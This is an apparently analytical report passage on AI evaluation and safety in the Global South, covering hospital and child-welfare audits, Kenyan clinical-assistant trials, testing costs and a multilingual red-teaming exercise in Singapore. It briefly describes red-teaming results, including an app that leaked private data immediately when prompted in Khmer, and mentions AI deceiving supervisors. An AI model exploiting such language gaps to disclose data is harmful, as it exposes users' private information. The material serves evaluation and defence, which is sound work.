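Some researchers want AI to be built with different values. Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa, holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a proposal to base AI governance on Ubuntu, with social progress, social harmony and human dignity as its pillars. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes right actions in Ubuntu as those that connect people rather than separate them. It presents this view as a supplement to ethics based on total welfare, individual interests or duty.

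*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) argues that relational ethics should influence how developers gather training data and who governs it afterwards, and that collection should be transparent. For example, a developer collecting Kinyarwanda conversations might negotiate permitted uses with the community as well as asking each speaker for consent.

Testing could also change. Developers commonly ask individuals to rate replies on their own. In a test based on Ubuntu, relatives or neighbours might discuss a reply together and judge how it would affect everyone involved. Suppose a son asks an assistant to help him keep a terminal diagnosis from his mother. Someone who puts individual choice first would probably mark down any reply that helped him. In a relational test, the group would consider whether the reply protected her dignity and helped the family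 care for her, and they might still decide that she should know. These works set out principles rather than experiments, so nobody can say yet whether such tests would lead to better models.

African philosophers have long argued about who may speak for a culture. Paulin Hountondji of Benin objected to "ethnophilosophy", the habit of attributing one shared philosophy to a whole people. In 2013, Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that Ubuntu no longer fits how many Africans live and that elites promote it for their own purposes. Other philosophers defend Ubuntu as a moral theory that anyone can assess on its merits, whether or not most Africans hold it.

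The objection matters in practice. In the account summarised in 2020, a community member can lose personhood and regain it. A developer who applied that idea carelessly might give less weight to people whose neighbours have rejected them, although the pillar of human dignity should count against this. Any panel that judges replies for a community would therefore need to include its dissenters. Ireri and colleagues, several of whom work at African institutions, don't appeal to Ubuntu in their account of misalignment.

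### Controlling a goal and choosing it

Keeping an AI system to its intended goal is a technical problem that every country shares. If researchers in Nairobi found a reliable way to stop goal misgeneralisation, developers in California could use it. Choosing the goal is a political matter, and better control doesn't make the choice wiser, because a perfectly controlled surveillance system could still serve a dictator.

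Kirk and colleagues object that alignment doesn't divide neatly into technical and moral parts. In work by Zhang and colleagues, for example, an apparently technical default restricted which values a model could learn. Developers often train models by asking people to choose among a few replies that a model has written. When the researchers generated four replies in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets on average included one that expressed traditional values, so most people who wanted such a reply couldn't choose it. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

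Developers can't avoid this by aiming for neutrality, which Buyl and colleagues think may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve". Developers can, however, publish the choices they make, including who rated the replies and which options the raters were given. A laboratory anywhere can test whether a clinical assistant still gives useful advice when the recommended drug runs out. But patients, health workers and lawmakers in Rwanda should decide whether the assistant puts a patient's wishes before her family's, and they may not all agree.

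## What have evaluations of deployed systems in the Global South found?

Someone has to check whether a clinical assistant works in the clinics that use it, but such checks are rare. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) looked for independent audits of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It found fewer than twenty over ten years, and ten to fifteen by its strictest definition. Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 known algorithms, though often no public record shows whether they are still in use.

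### How the count works

Both authors write for the Eticas Foundation, the nonprofit arm of an auditing firm. They define an audit as a structured, independent study that examines the training data, behaviour or effects of one system in use or close to deployment, and documents the findings. They exclude journalism, advocacy and reviews of a whole country's readiness for AI.

Evaluations of deployed systems in the Global South include five audits in Latin America. Eticas did three of them, but its clients never released two of the reports. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires studied a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found contaminated training data. In a court case over Buenos Aires's facial recognition system, technical examiners found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives the system was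 meant for. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

The three audits from India found that commercial face and speech recognition services worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Some attempts fail because auditors can't get access to the system, as happened when Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

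That makes eight named audits, six of them public. The published total must include some looser assessments, but it can't count each one separately, because Eticas's own thirteen short assessments in Africa and Asia-Pacific and more than a dozen by a Chilean university laboratory would bring it above thirty. The count also leaves out medical trials, although a good trial of an AI tool in a working clinic seems to meet the definition.

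For comparison, Galdon Clavell and Magaard point to Britain, where 524 firms sell services for checking AI. But they don't count the audits published in rich countries, where publication can also be rare. Fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on hiring algorithms published the audit it requires. The count of audits in the South is therefore better evidence that audits are scarce there than of how far the South lags behind. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also want funders to require independent evaluation, which would bring more work to firms like Eticas.

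### Robot Laura

Robot Laura warns hospital staff in Brazil that a patient may be getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no other fully published audit of this kind in Latin America.

According to IDB's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021), the developers trained Robô Laura on about 121,000 cases from six hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital. The system uses a patient's age, sex, ward, length of stay and five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours. Each hospital's medical team sets the threshold for high risk. Earlier studies had reported that the system's approach ranked patients by risk much better than the standard warning score, but none had checked whether it worked equally well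 for different groups.

The auditors interviewed developers and hospital staff, reviewed how the system, Laura, handled personal data, and analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. Laura predicted that 31.2% of the men would die, but 17.4% did. For women, it predicted 26.2%, but 12.3% died. The developers deliberately made it overpredict deaths because a missed warning can be fatal, while a false alarm takes up some staff time. The overprediction kept missed cases to 5–6%.

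Laura performed worse for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the men it flagged died, compared with 39% of the women. It also missed deaths among these women more often than the auditors' fairness limit allowed, so the group had both more false alarms and more missed warnings. The auditors recommended that hospitals warn staff about this, and that the developers recalibrate the system and publish its error rates for each group.

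A single hospital's records probably include few deaths among women under 40, so the exact figures are uncertain. Using death as the outcome also inflates the number of false alarms, because an alert counts as wrong if a nurse responds to it and saves the patient. If staff save young women more often than other patients, that could explain some of the false alarms for young women, but not the missed warnings.

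The audit didn't test whether Laura saves lives. An earlier study of 60 patients found that the average time to care fell from 305 to 280 minutes after a hospital introduced the system, with no significant change in how soon patients got antibiotics.

The bank, as the audit's client, had an interest in the product. IDB acknowledges that Laura's makers were partners in its regional AI initiative and volunteered for the audit. In July 2020 it had also approved a $160,000 project, *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, to help hospitals screen emergency patients. The audit it published still criticised the product.

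### Faults that recur

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe four faults that recur across their work: a target that is a poor proxy for the real aim, performance claims that ignore how rare an event is, people missing from the training data, and bias that remains after sensitive information is removed. The clearest examples all come from one system, which a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas delivered its audit of the system in March 2020. Outsiders can't check the findings because the institutions behind the audit never released the report, and a confidentiality agreement prevents Eticas from naming the country.

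Officials presented the score as a measure of how likely a child was to need protection. The developers couldn't observe that directly, so they tried five substitutes and chose the one the model predicted best, which was entry into a protection programme that separated the child from the family. A badly abused child whose case never reached the agency therefore counted as safe in the training data. The model learned to find children who resembled the agency's past cases, who were not necessarily those in most danger.

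The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents every month, although its developers had left both groups out of training and testing. Many migrant children were probably missing from the government's records because they had no national identification number. The model rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, which might reflect the missing records more than any real difference in danger. Eticas's shorter assessments found milder cases of unrepresentative data. In Rwanda, for example, a landslide warning system relied on historical records that didn't represent where people now live and build.

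The developers had excluded indigenous status from the model to prevent discrimination, but it still rated non-indigenous children as high-risk only 78% as often as indigenous children. Scores rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell, and these variables can act as proxies for indigenous status. A model can therefore treat a poor indigenous district differently without data on who is indigenous.

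The model could still be accurate despite the unequal scores, because indigenous children may have entered the programme more often. But if they entered more often because officials treated their families more harshly, an accurate model would repeat that treatment. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, so that someone could check.

### When most alerts are wrong

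The child-welfare model's headline score was an area under the curve of 0.94. This means that if one child who later entered the programme and one who didn't were picked at random, the model would score the first child higher 94% of the time. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of separation inflates this figure, but the figure takes no account of rarity, so a caseworker can't use it to tell how many alerts will be right.

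In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people have a condition. A test detects it in 80% of those who have it and correctly clears 90% of those who don't.

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged, or 7.5%, have the condition. The test gives the right answer for 89.9% of people, but this figure is misleading because flagging nobody would be right for 99% of people while helping none of them.

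If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had the condition, the same test would flag 1,700 people, and about 47% of them would have it. A tool that performed well in a specialist hospital, where many patients are seriously ill, can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags in a village clinic, even if it distinguishes sick people from healthy ones equally well in both places.

The child-welfare system was predicting a much rarer event. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families and entered the programme. The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores, a group that included 73% of those who entered. Out of 10,000 children, it would flag 500, including about 22 of the 30 who were later separated, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

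That is still about 15 times better than choosing children at random, so the list could help an office decide which families to visit first, but it would be a very poor reason to take a child away. A caseworker who heard "94%" might make that mistake or assume that a child without an alert was safe.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Evaluations have found benefits too. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer still makes every decision. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

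*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with others who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the care using written records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, though many of those errors may have been minor.

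In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A tool that prompts staff to write fuller notes can also make care look better to someone who sees only the notes. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, so a more independent test was important.

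In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a generative AI decision support tool at Penda's clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed urgent or hospital care, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

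After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

Care did appear to improve, as it had in the earlier study. Expert doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool. They also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, which may limit how much it helps patients. The doctors judged that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice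 were unjustified.

The model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The researchers linked none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. However, they estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

Rare benefits are just as hard to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who says the tool helped her notice an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Noticing it may have saved the child's life, but the trial was too small to show how often the tool helps in this way.

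At Penda in Kenya, AI support clearly improved clinicians' decisions and records, but nobody has yet shown that patients recovered better. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* omits this main result. The United Nations panel nonetheless wrote of improved outcomes from AI support in Kenya.

The result may not carry over to other clinics. Penda is a private urban network with electronic records, regular audits and peer review. Agweyu and colleagues think its high standards may have left less room for improvement, in which case the tool could help more in a clinic with lower standards. But it could help less there if the connection often fails or the pharmacy lacks the recommended drug.

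Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. Ethics committees and an independent board oversaw the trial, but they don't supervise the tool's everyday use.

### The plan for 1,000 clinics

The Gates Foundation, which paid for the trial, is also OpenAI's partner in Horizon1000, the plan for African clinics. The partners aim to reach all 1,000 clinics by 2028 (Fortune, 2026). Bill Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries after Rwanda, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare*. The $50 million includes money, technology and technical support, and averages $50,000 per clinic.

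GeekWire reports that the partners promise tools that follow national clinical guidelines and are accurate, private and secure. These are design goals, and none commits the partners to an independent study of patient outcomes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that requires such a study as a condition of its AI grants. The foundation sometimes chooses to pay for one, as it did with its Kenyan trial.

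A plan of this size could let the partners answer questions that the Kenyan trial couldn't. Most clinics will have to wait anyway, so the partners could randomly choose which ones get the tools first, then compare patients there with patients at clinics still waiting. Including a hundred patients from each clinic would give a sample of 100,000.

Comparing each clinic before and after it gets the tools would be easier but could mislead. Adegoke (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the launch came about a year after the American government shut down its aid agency, USAID. If a clinic lost staff or medicines to aid cuts, its patients might do worse even if the AI tool helped.

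### Why people give AI harder tasks

AI also fills gaps left by a shortage of experts in fields other than health. In *Building LLMs?*, a University of California, Berkeley study, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks than those in the North, and were more positive about them.

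Popken and Raman explain this by what people would have without a language model. Where institutions are overstretched, the model may stand in for a lawyer or teacher people could not afford, so even mediocre legal advice can be a gain. But the same shortage of professionals means there may be nobody to notice when the advice is wrong.

The study's examples fit this explanation only partly. In Singapore, a chatbot explains procedure to people in small claims tribunals, where lawyers don't take part anyway. Singapore is also rich, as are Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the sources of two of the other examples. Journalists in South Africa and India use the models for routine sports and weather reports, leaving the harder work to people. The study had just over two interviewees per country, so it can suggest why people rely on AI but not how many do.

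Popken and Raman also interviewed AI companies. None said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once, so the companies may not know where people use their models for the most demanding work.

### What the cases show about catastrophic risk

Most of the systems in these audits do one narrow job. Laura predicts deaths from vital signs, and the child-welfare model ranks government records. Neither could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Their errors cause ordinary harm, such as a missed warning in a hospital or a visit to the wrong family. The audits provide good evidence that systems with real power over people in the South often operate without independent checks, but almost none about whether frontier models are more dangerous there.

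Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes won't fill this gap, because governments set them up to study the capabilities of frontier models rather than systems in use. This understates the scope of the institutes' work, since their joint tests in Swahili and Telugu covered privacy and everyday crime. But those tests examined models on their own, and no institute sent anyone to a hospital or a welfare office.

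AI Consult is the most relevant of these systems to frontier safety because it runs on a general-purpose model. Penda designed it so that another model could easily replace GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial's results appeared in 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the trial's safety findings apply only to the version tested.

Replacing a model could also create a larger danger. If 1,000 clinics used the same model and an update introduced a serious dosing error, all of them could start giving the wrong dose on the same day. The number of deaths would depend on how quickly someone noticed the error, which would be harder to spot where records are poor. None of these evaluations tested for this. A health ministry could guard against it by giving each update to a few clinics first and comparing their prescriptions with those from other clinics.

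## What would inclusive safety research require in practice?

To try an AI update in a few clinics before a thousand others get it, a health ministry needs test questions like the ones its patients ask and people who can judge the answers. It also needs the power to stop the rollout, which a test can't give it. Ireri and colleagues think tests for severe risks would have the same goals in Africa as anywhere else. In practice, though, evaluators there have less money, less data and often less time before a system goes into use.

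### A low-cost programme

A small team cannot test for most dangers, so it starts by choosing which ones to pursue. It lists the ways a system could cause harm, using the threat-modelling methods that Ireri and colleagues recommend. It then roughly estimates the loss from each and keeps the ones that could be severe. For a clinical assistant, the team would keep a dosing error that reached every clinic on the same day and drop awkward grammar.

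Researchers can run safety tests with free software such as Inspect, an open-source program built by Britain's AI Security Institute that gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results in a way that others can repeat. Control Arena does something similar for AI agents. A team in Kampala could keep the scoring rules and change the setting, so that an agent has to plan medicine deliveries during a fuel shortage. But these tools don't supply questions in Luganda, and they won't show what happens when a clinic loses power unless the simulation includes power cuts.

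The first round of testing should be cheap. A small model can read all the answers and pass only the difficult ones to an expensive model or a person. The team can also compress a large open model, by storing its internal numbers less precisely, so that it runs on a cheaper computer. Both methods can hide failures. Compression may change a model's answers, so the team should check any alarming result on the full version. Small models tend to be weakest in languages with little available text, so they may miss dangerous answers in the languages the team wants to test.

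Reviewers can estimate that error by reading some of the answers the small model did not flag. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 answers. Reviewers read all 500, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 9,500. If 6 of those 300 are dangerous, the small model has probably missed about 190 in total, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

Only dangers that still look serious after this round justify expensive tests, such as having nurses treat actors who play patients while the connection fails. If the team publishes its methods, a team in Malawi can translate the tests instead of designing new ones. In the joint test of ten languages by government institutes, Vij and colleagues had Singapore's institute run the tests for every language and each institute judge the answers in its own language.

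Time is also a constraint. A detailed local test may be ready only after a ministry has bought the system, while a quick one may rely on crude substitutes for local conditions. Keeping a tested set of questions to reuse on the next model would reduce the delay.

### What the tests cost

The computing prices below come from Ireri and colleagues and date from early 2026. The last row shows the prize money for a contest in red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with Britain's institute, and several leading developers co-sponsored it.

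| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 50 million tokens of output from a leading commercial model | $500, at $10 per million |
| Computer for a mid-sized open model (70 billion parameters) | $4,500–9,000 |
| Refurbished cluster for the largest open models | $40,000–300,000 or more |
| Prizes in a large red-teaming contest | $171,800 |

Ireri and colleagues write that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At the price they give, 50 million tokens would cost $500, so $6,000 looks like the cost of using that many every month for a year. Input text, repeated runs and additional models would raise the cost, but computing seems to be a smaller barrier than it would be at $6,000 a month.

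Human review may well cost more than computing. Two reviewers who each read 3,000 answers and spend three minutes on each would work 300 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of $15 an hour, that would cost $4,500, not including the fee for a doctor to settle their disagreements.

### How to build a local test set

Translating existing prompts is the quickest way to test a model's safety in more languages. *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company Cohere tested a model in nine languages. Cohere machine-translated English prompts about misinformation, violence and hate, and annotators then corrected them and made them sound natural. Using the same prompts in every language let Cohere compare the scores directly, but it limited the test to dangers that someone had thought of in English.

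*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to reduce this bias. Reviewers can label which questions in an existing set depend on a particular culture, or authors can write new questions from local sources such as school exams. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, used the second. National teams first listed at least 56 keywords for each of nine themes, such as food and transport, then found local texts and wrote questions from them. Starting with a list keeps authors from writing too many questions about the same topic. A safety team could likewise list local poisons, scams and insults before its native speakers write prompts.

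At least two people should judge each answer, and the team should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer calls 20 of 100 answers harmful, and they agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), so κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Their 84% agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

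*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as its main judge. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the answers, a 5% sample, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and the human labels was κ = 0.64, but that figure doesn't show how much the annotators agreed with each other. If they often disagreed, the instructions may have been vague, or speakers of the language may judge the same answer differently. The final labels would hide such a difference, so teams should publish the original labels as well.

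Fluent speakers of a language can't always tell whether an answer in it is dangerous. A clinician has to check the doses in medical answers, and a lawyer or conflict specialist may need to check other answers.

Testers should not publish everything. If they discover wording in Hausa that gets weapons advice from a model, they should send it to the developer privately and publish only the type of failure and how often it occurred. Keeping some ordinary test questions secret also helps, because a developer that trained on them could raise its score without making the model safer.

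### A red-teaming exercise in nine countries

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and from three richer countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the event as one of the largest public red-teaming exercises that outsiders have run on models in use.

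IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains how the organisers chose what to test. They started with categories from an American test of bias, asked the participants for local examples and had them vote on priorities. The Indian team added caste, and the South Korean team added physical appearance. The Vietnamese team pointed out that prejudice in Vietnam is often directed at young people.

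Participants then made everyday requests instead of trying to trick the models. One wrote in Hindi that a man called Samar was very dirty and asked for six jobs he might have. The model's suggestions included sewer cleaner and carcass disposal worker, and the tester objected that the model had linked dirtiness with manual labour. Annotators decided whether to accept each complaint.

| Language | Answers that testers flagged | Complaints that annotators accepted | Share accepted |
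|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |

IMDA treats the gap between English and the regional languages as a sign, though not proof, that safeguards are weaker outside English. But the percentages are shares of answers that testers had already flagged, so they don't show how often the models were biased. IMDA's staff also scored only the English answers, while one annotator from each country scored those in that country's language. If IMDA's staff were stricter, that alone could explain the gap.

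The largest difference was for prejudices particular to one country, such as caste. Annotators accepted 77% of complaints about them in regional languages, but IMDA's staff accepted only 44% in English. The models may have behaved worse in regional languages, or the staff in Singapore may have failed to recognise an Indian or Korean prejudice. Having the same bilingual judges score both sets would help separate these explanations.

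Judging the answers was the hardest part of the exercise. Annotators struggled to finish in time and disliked having to call every answer harmful or harmless. In one disputed case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester saw regional bias, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. IMDA recommends budgeting for annotation from the start and says several annotators per language would have helped.

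IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, which tested AI apps for leaks of private data. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part, this time including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. One participant needed over an hour to extract data from an app in English, but the same app disclosed it immediately in Khmer. Other teams would need few resources to check whether that was typical.

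### Is the main obstacle capacity or money?

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, focus on capacity, meaning skilled researchers, evidence about local effects, and testing methods and platforms. Because national plans for governing AI can take two years or more, they want the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries initiated, to bring existing experts together immediately and then set up a permanent regional task force. The task force would check whether models in use meet safety standards and help countries build their own units. Wiaterek and her co-authors also warn that governments missing from international forums won't receive important information about risks, because nobody will volunteer it.

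Galdon Clavell and Magaard think auditors are scarce mainly because there is too little paid work for them. Their organisation, Eticas, carried out evaluations in the South only when a funder chose to pay for them, and no law or standing grant condition required any of them. In thirteen assessments with Germany's development agency, project teams willingly shared their code and data, but a team that followed all the advice gained no certificate, government contract or better funding.

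Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350–600 million spent each year specifically on AI for development. One percent of that would be $3.5–6 million a year, enough for many small evaluations. They want funders to adopt five conditions:

- Require independent evaluation in proportion to a system's power over people, and pay for it from the deployment budget.
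- Measure what happens to people instead of relying on model scores, and have communities and local experts help judge the results.
- Include AI risks in the vetting and impact studies that funders already carry out.
- Put publication in the contract before anyone knows the results.
- Pay for tools that work with any company's model.

They add that people in the region should do the work, since otherwise the money would go to more Northern auditors. The condition on publication would be the easiest to adopt, and it would have prevented clients from withholding two of Eticas's audits.

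When leading medical journals made the registration of clinical trials a condition of publication in 2005, registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. But medicine already had people who knew how to run trials. Few employers published the audits required by New York City's law on hiring algorithms, even though American auditors were available. A requirement therefore needs enforcement as well as people to do the work.

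Galdon Clavell and Magaard also give evidence for the opposing view when they call state capacity the "binding constraint". A landslide warning is useless if officials can't get it to the village. Money can pay for an audit within months, but building a ministry that can act on the findings takes longer. Amnesty International couldn't get access to Telangana's welfare system, for reasons other than a lack of money or skill.

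The case for funding evaluations is stronger for narrow systems such as crop maps and hospital alerts, because small teams have already assessed them on modest budgets. Testing whether frontier models can help with weapons takes rarer skills, and a grant won't be enough to train an Amharic-speaking biosecurity specialist by next year. A funder could learn more by adding an evaluation requirement to a randomly chosen half of its new grants and seeing who does the work. If local teams did it well within two years, demand had been lacking, but if only firms from London and Madrid applied, training would have to come first.

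### What developers would have to share

Outside testers need access before a model's release, because withdrawing a model is much harder once clinics depend on it. Testers also need to know how people use the model. A monthly count of health questions in Kinyarwanda, with the number of serious errors users reported, would help a Rwandan evaluator estimate exposure without seeing anyone's conversations. Developers have to name someone to receive findings, set a deadline for replies and say which failures would delay a release.

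So far, companies have promised much less. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, leading developers pledged, in the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, to share usage data and develop tests of performance in many languages. The usage data could be very helpful if companies break it down by country, language and task. However, neither pledge gives outsiders access before release or obliges a company to act on what they find.

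IMDA tested models in 2024 with their developers' agreement, but the models were already in use. It didn't publish separate results for each model, partly because testers gave the models different prompts, so a ministry couldn't use the results to choose a supplier.

Some developers offer researchers free access or computing, and Ireri and colleagues advise African teams to apply for it. This makes testing affordable, but a team that depends on a company's credits has a reason not to embarrass it. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, model credits and technical help for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but see a similar problem. They worry that many services will depend on one company's model and that company's own tests, and will struggle if the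 subsidy ends.

Companies can fairly object that nobody can test everything. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful work with communities could extend to thousands of languages and continue as models change, according to Digital Watch. The Masakhane African Language Hub works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. A developer could start with languages in which many people already ask its model about medicine or money, and warn people who use other languages that it hasn't tested the model in them.

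Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the same meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Governments can create a penalty through procurement, as Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab suggested. A health ministry could make payment depend on the system passing a test in the local language, and keep the right to suspend the system if it fails. Safety findings would then have consequences even in a country with no AI law, provided the ministry could do without the supplier.

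### Participation without influence

IMDA acknowledges that the small national groups that took part in Singapore may not represent their countries' diversity. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. India's six participants tested only English and Hindi. Professors can recognise an insult to sewer cleaners, but they may not know what these workers ask a chatbot.

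Partners can also have conflicts of interest. AI Singapore was both Singapore's partner institute and the developer of one of the models being tested. The organisers reduced this conflict by hiding the models' names from the testers.

Another failure is relying on free labour. IMDA encourages users to volunteer testimony and opinions for research, and volunteers have built much of the data and software for neglected languages. This can be fair if the volunteers choose the project and control what they make, but it is harder to defend when a company puts their work into a product it sells. Relying on unpaid work also excludes people who can't afford to do it.

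People can also be consulted while others make every important decision. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the network's launch that governance is fundamentally about power. Wiaterek and her co-authors want African experts to contribute their own research, not merely to take part as people whom AI affects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want senior jobs in the region and professionals with enough standing to refuse bad work. The questions below are a rough test of whether research meets these demands.

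| Question | Singapore exercise, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Did participants choose which harms to test? | Largely. They voted, and the organisers combined the results into five categories. |
| Did local people judge the answers? | Yes in regional languages, but IMDA's staff judged the English ones. |
| Can outsiders use the results? | Partly. IMDA published its method and totals, but not results for each model. |
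| Did developers have to respond? | No. IMDA gave them recommendations. |

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls Singapore's work a "bright spot", which is a fair description of its choice of harms. But the main outcomes IMDA lists are a method, a classification of biases and a first measurement, and none of these is a change to a model.

### Would general safety methods do more good?

A donor with $100,000 could reasonably decline to pay for any of this. A reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their supervisors would protect people everywhere, while a Hausa test set mainly protects Hausa speakers and may go out of date with the next model. AI safety is a small field, so moving money and people to local tests could noticeably slow research on problems that every country shares.

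A safety method that works only in some languages is not general. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested English refusal training on a large model, it worked far less well in Slovenian, so a laboratory that had tested only in English would have thought the problem nearly solved. Testing AI systems where they are used also doesn't always compete for money with research on deceptive AI, since a health foundation that declines to test its clinical assistant is unlikely to fund that research instead.

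The objection still holds for some projects. A collection of regional stereotypes can help make chatbots fairer, but it will probably reveal little about whether people can keep control of powerful systems. Donors concerned only with extinction should fund local tests that could expose a weakness in a general safety method, and leave other projects to other funders.

The value of a local test also depends on what happens afterwards. As a rough guide, the harm it prevents per dollar is

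p × q × H / C

where p is the chance that the test finds a serious flaw that cheaper tests would miss, q is the chance that someone then fixes it, H is the harm the flaw would have caused and C is the cost. Suppose a $50,000 test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would kill 100 people. If the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it, the test prevents five deaths on average, at $10,000 each. If nobody is responsible for acting on the finding and q falls to 2%, each death prevented costs $250,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a channel to the developer can matter as much as a better test.

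Researchers could get better evidence by taking several new safety methods that work in English and having native speakers test them in ten languages from different regions, with both translated and locally written prompts. If the methods nearly always worked in the other languages, donors would have good reason to spend most of their money on general research. If the methods often failed, and the locally written prompts exposed failures that the translated ones missed, general research would have to include local testing. Donors could also publish what each local test cost, which serious flaws it found and whether anyone fixed them, so that later donors could replace the invented numbers with real ones.

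## Who decides what counts as AI safety, and what do Southern governments want?

No single body decides what counts as an AI safety problem. Companies set limits in their own policies, a few legislatures define severe harm in law, and government institutes choose what to test. A donor can pay for a safety test in Hausa but can't make anyone treat a failure as a safety problem. International bodies compare methods and review the evidence. Governments from the Global South take part in some of the reviewing but in very little of the testing.

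### Who sits where

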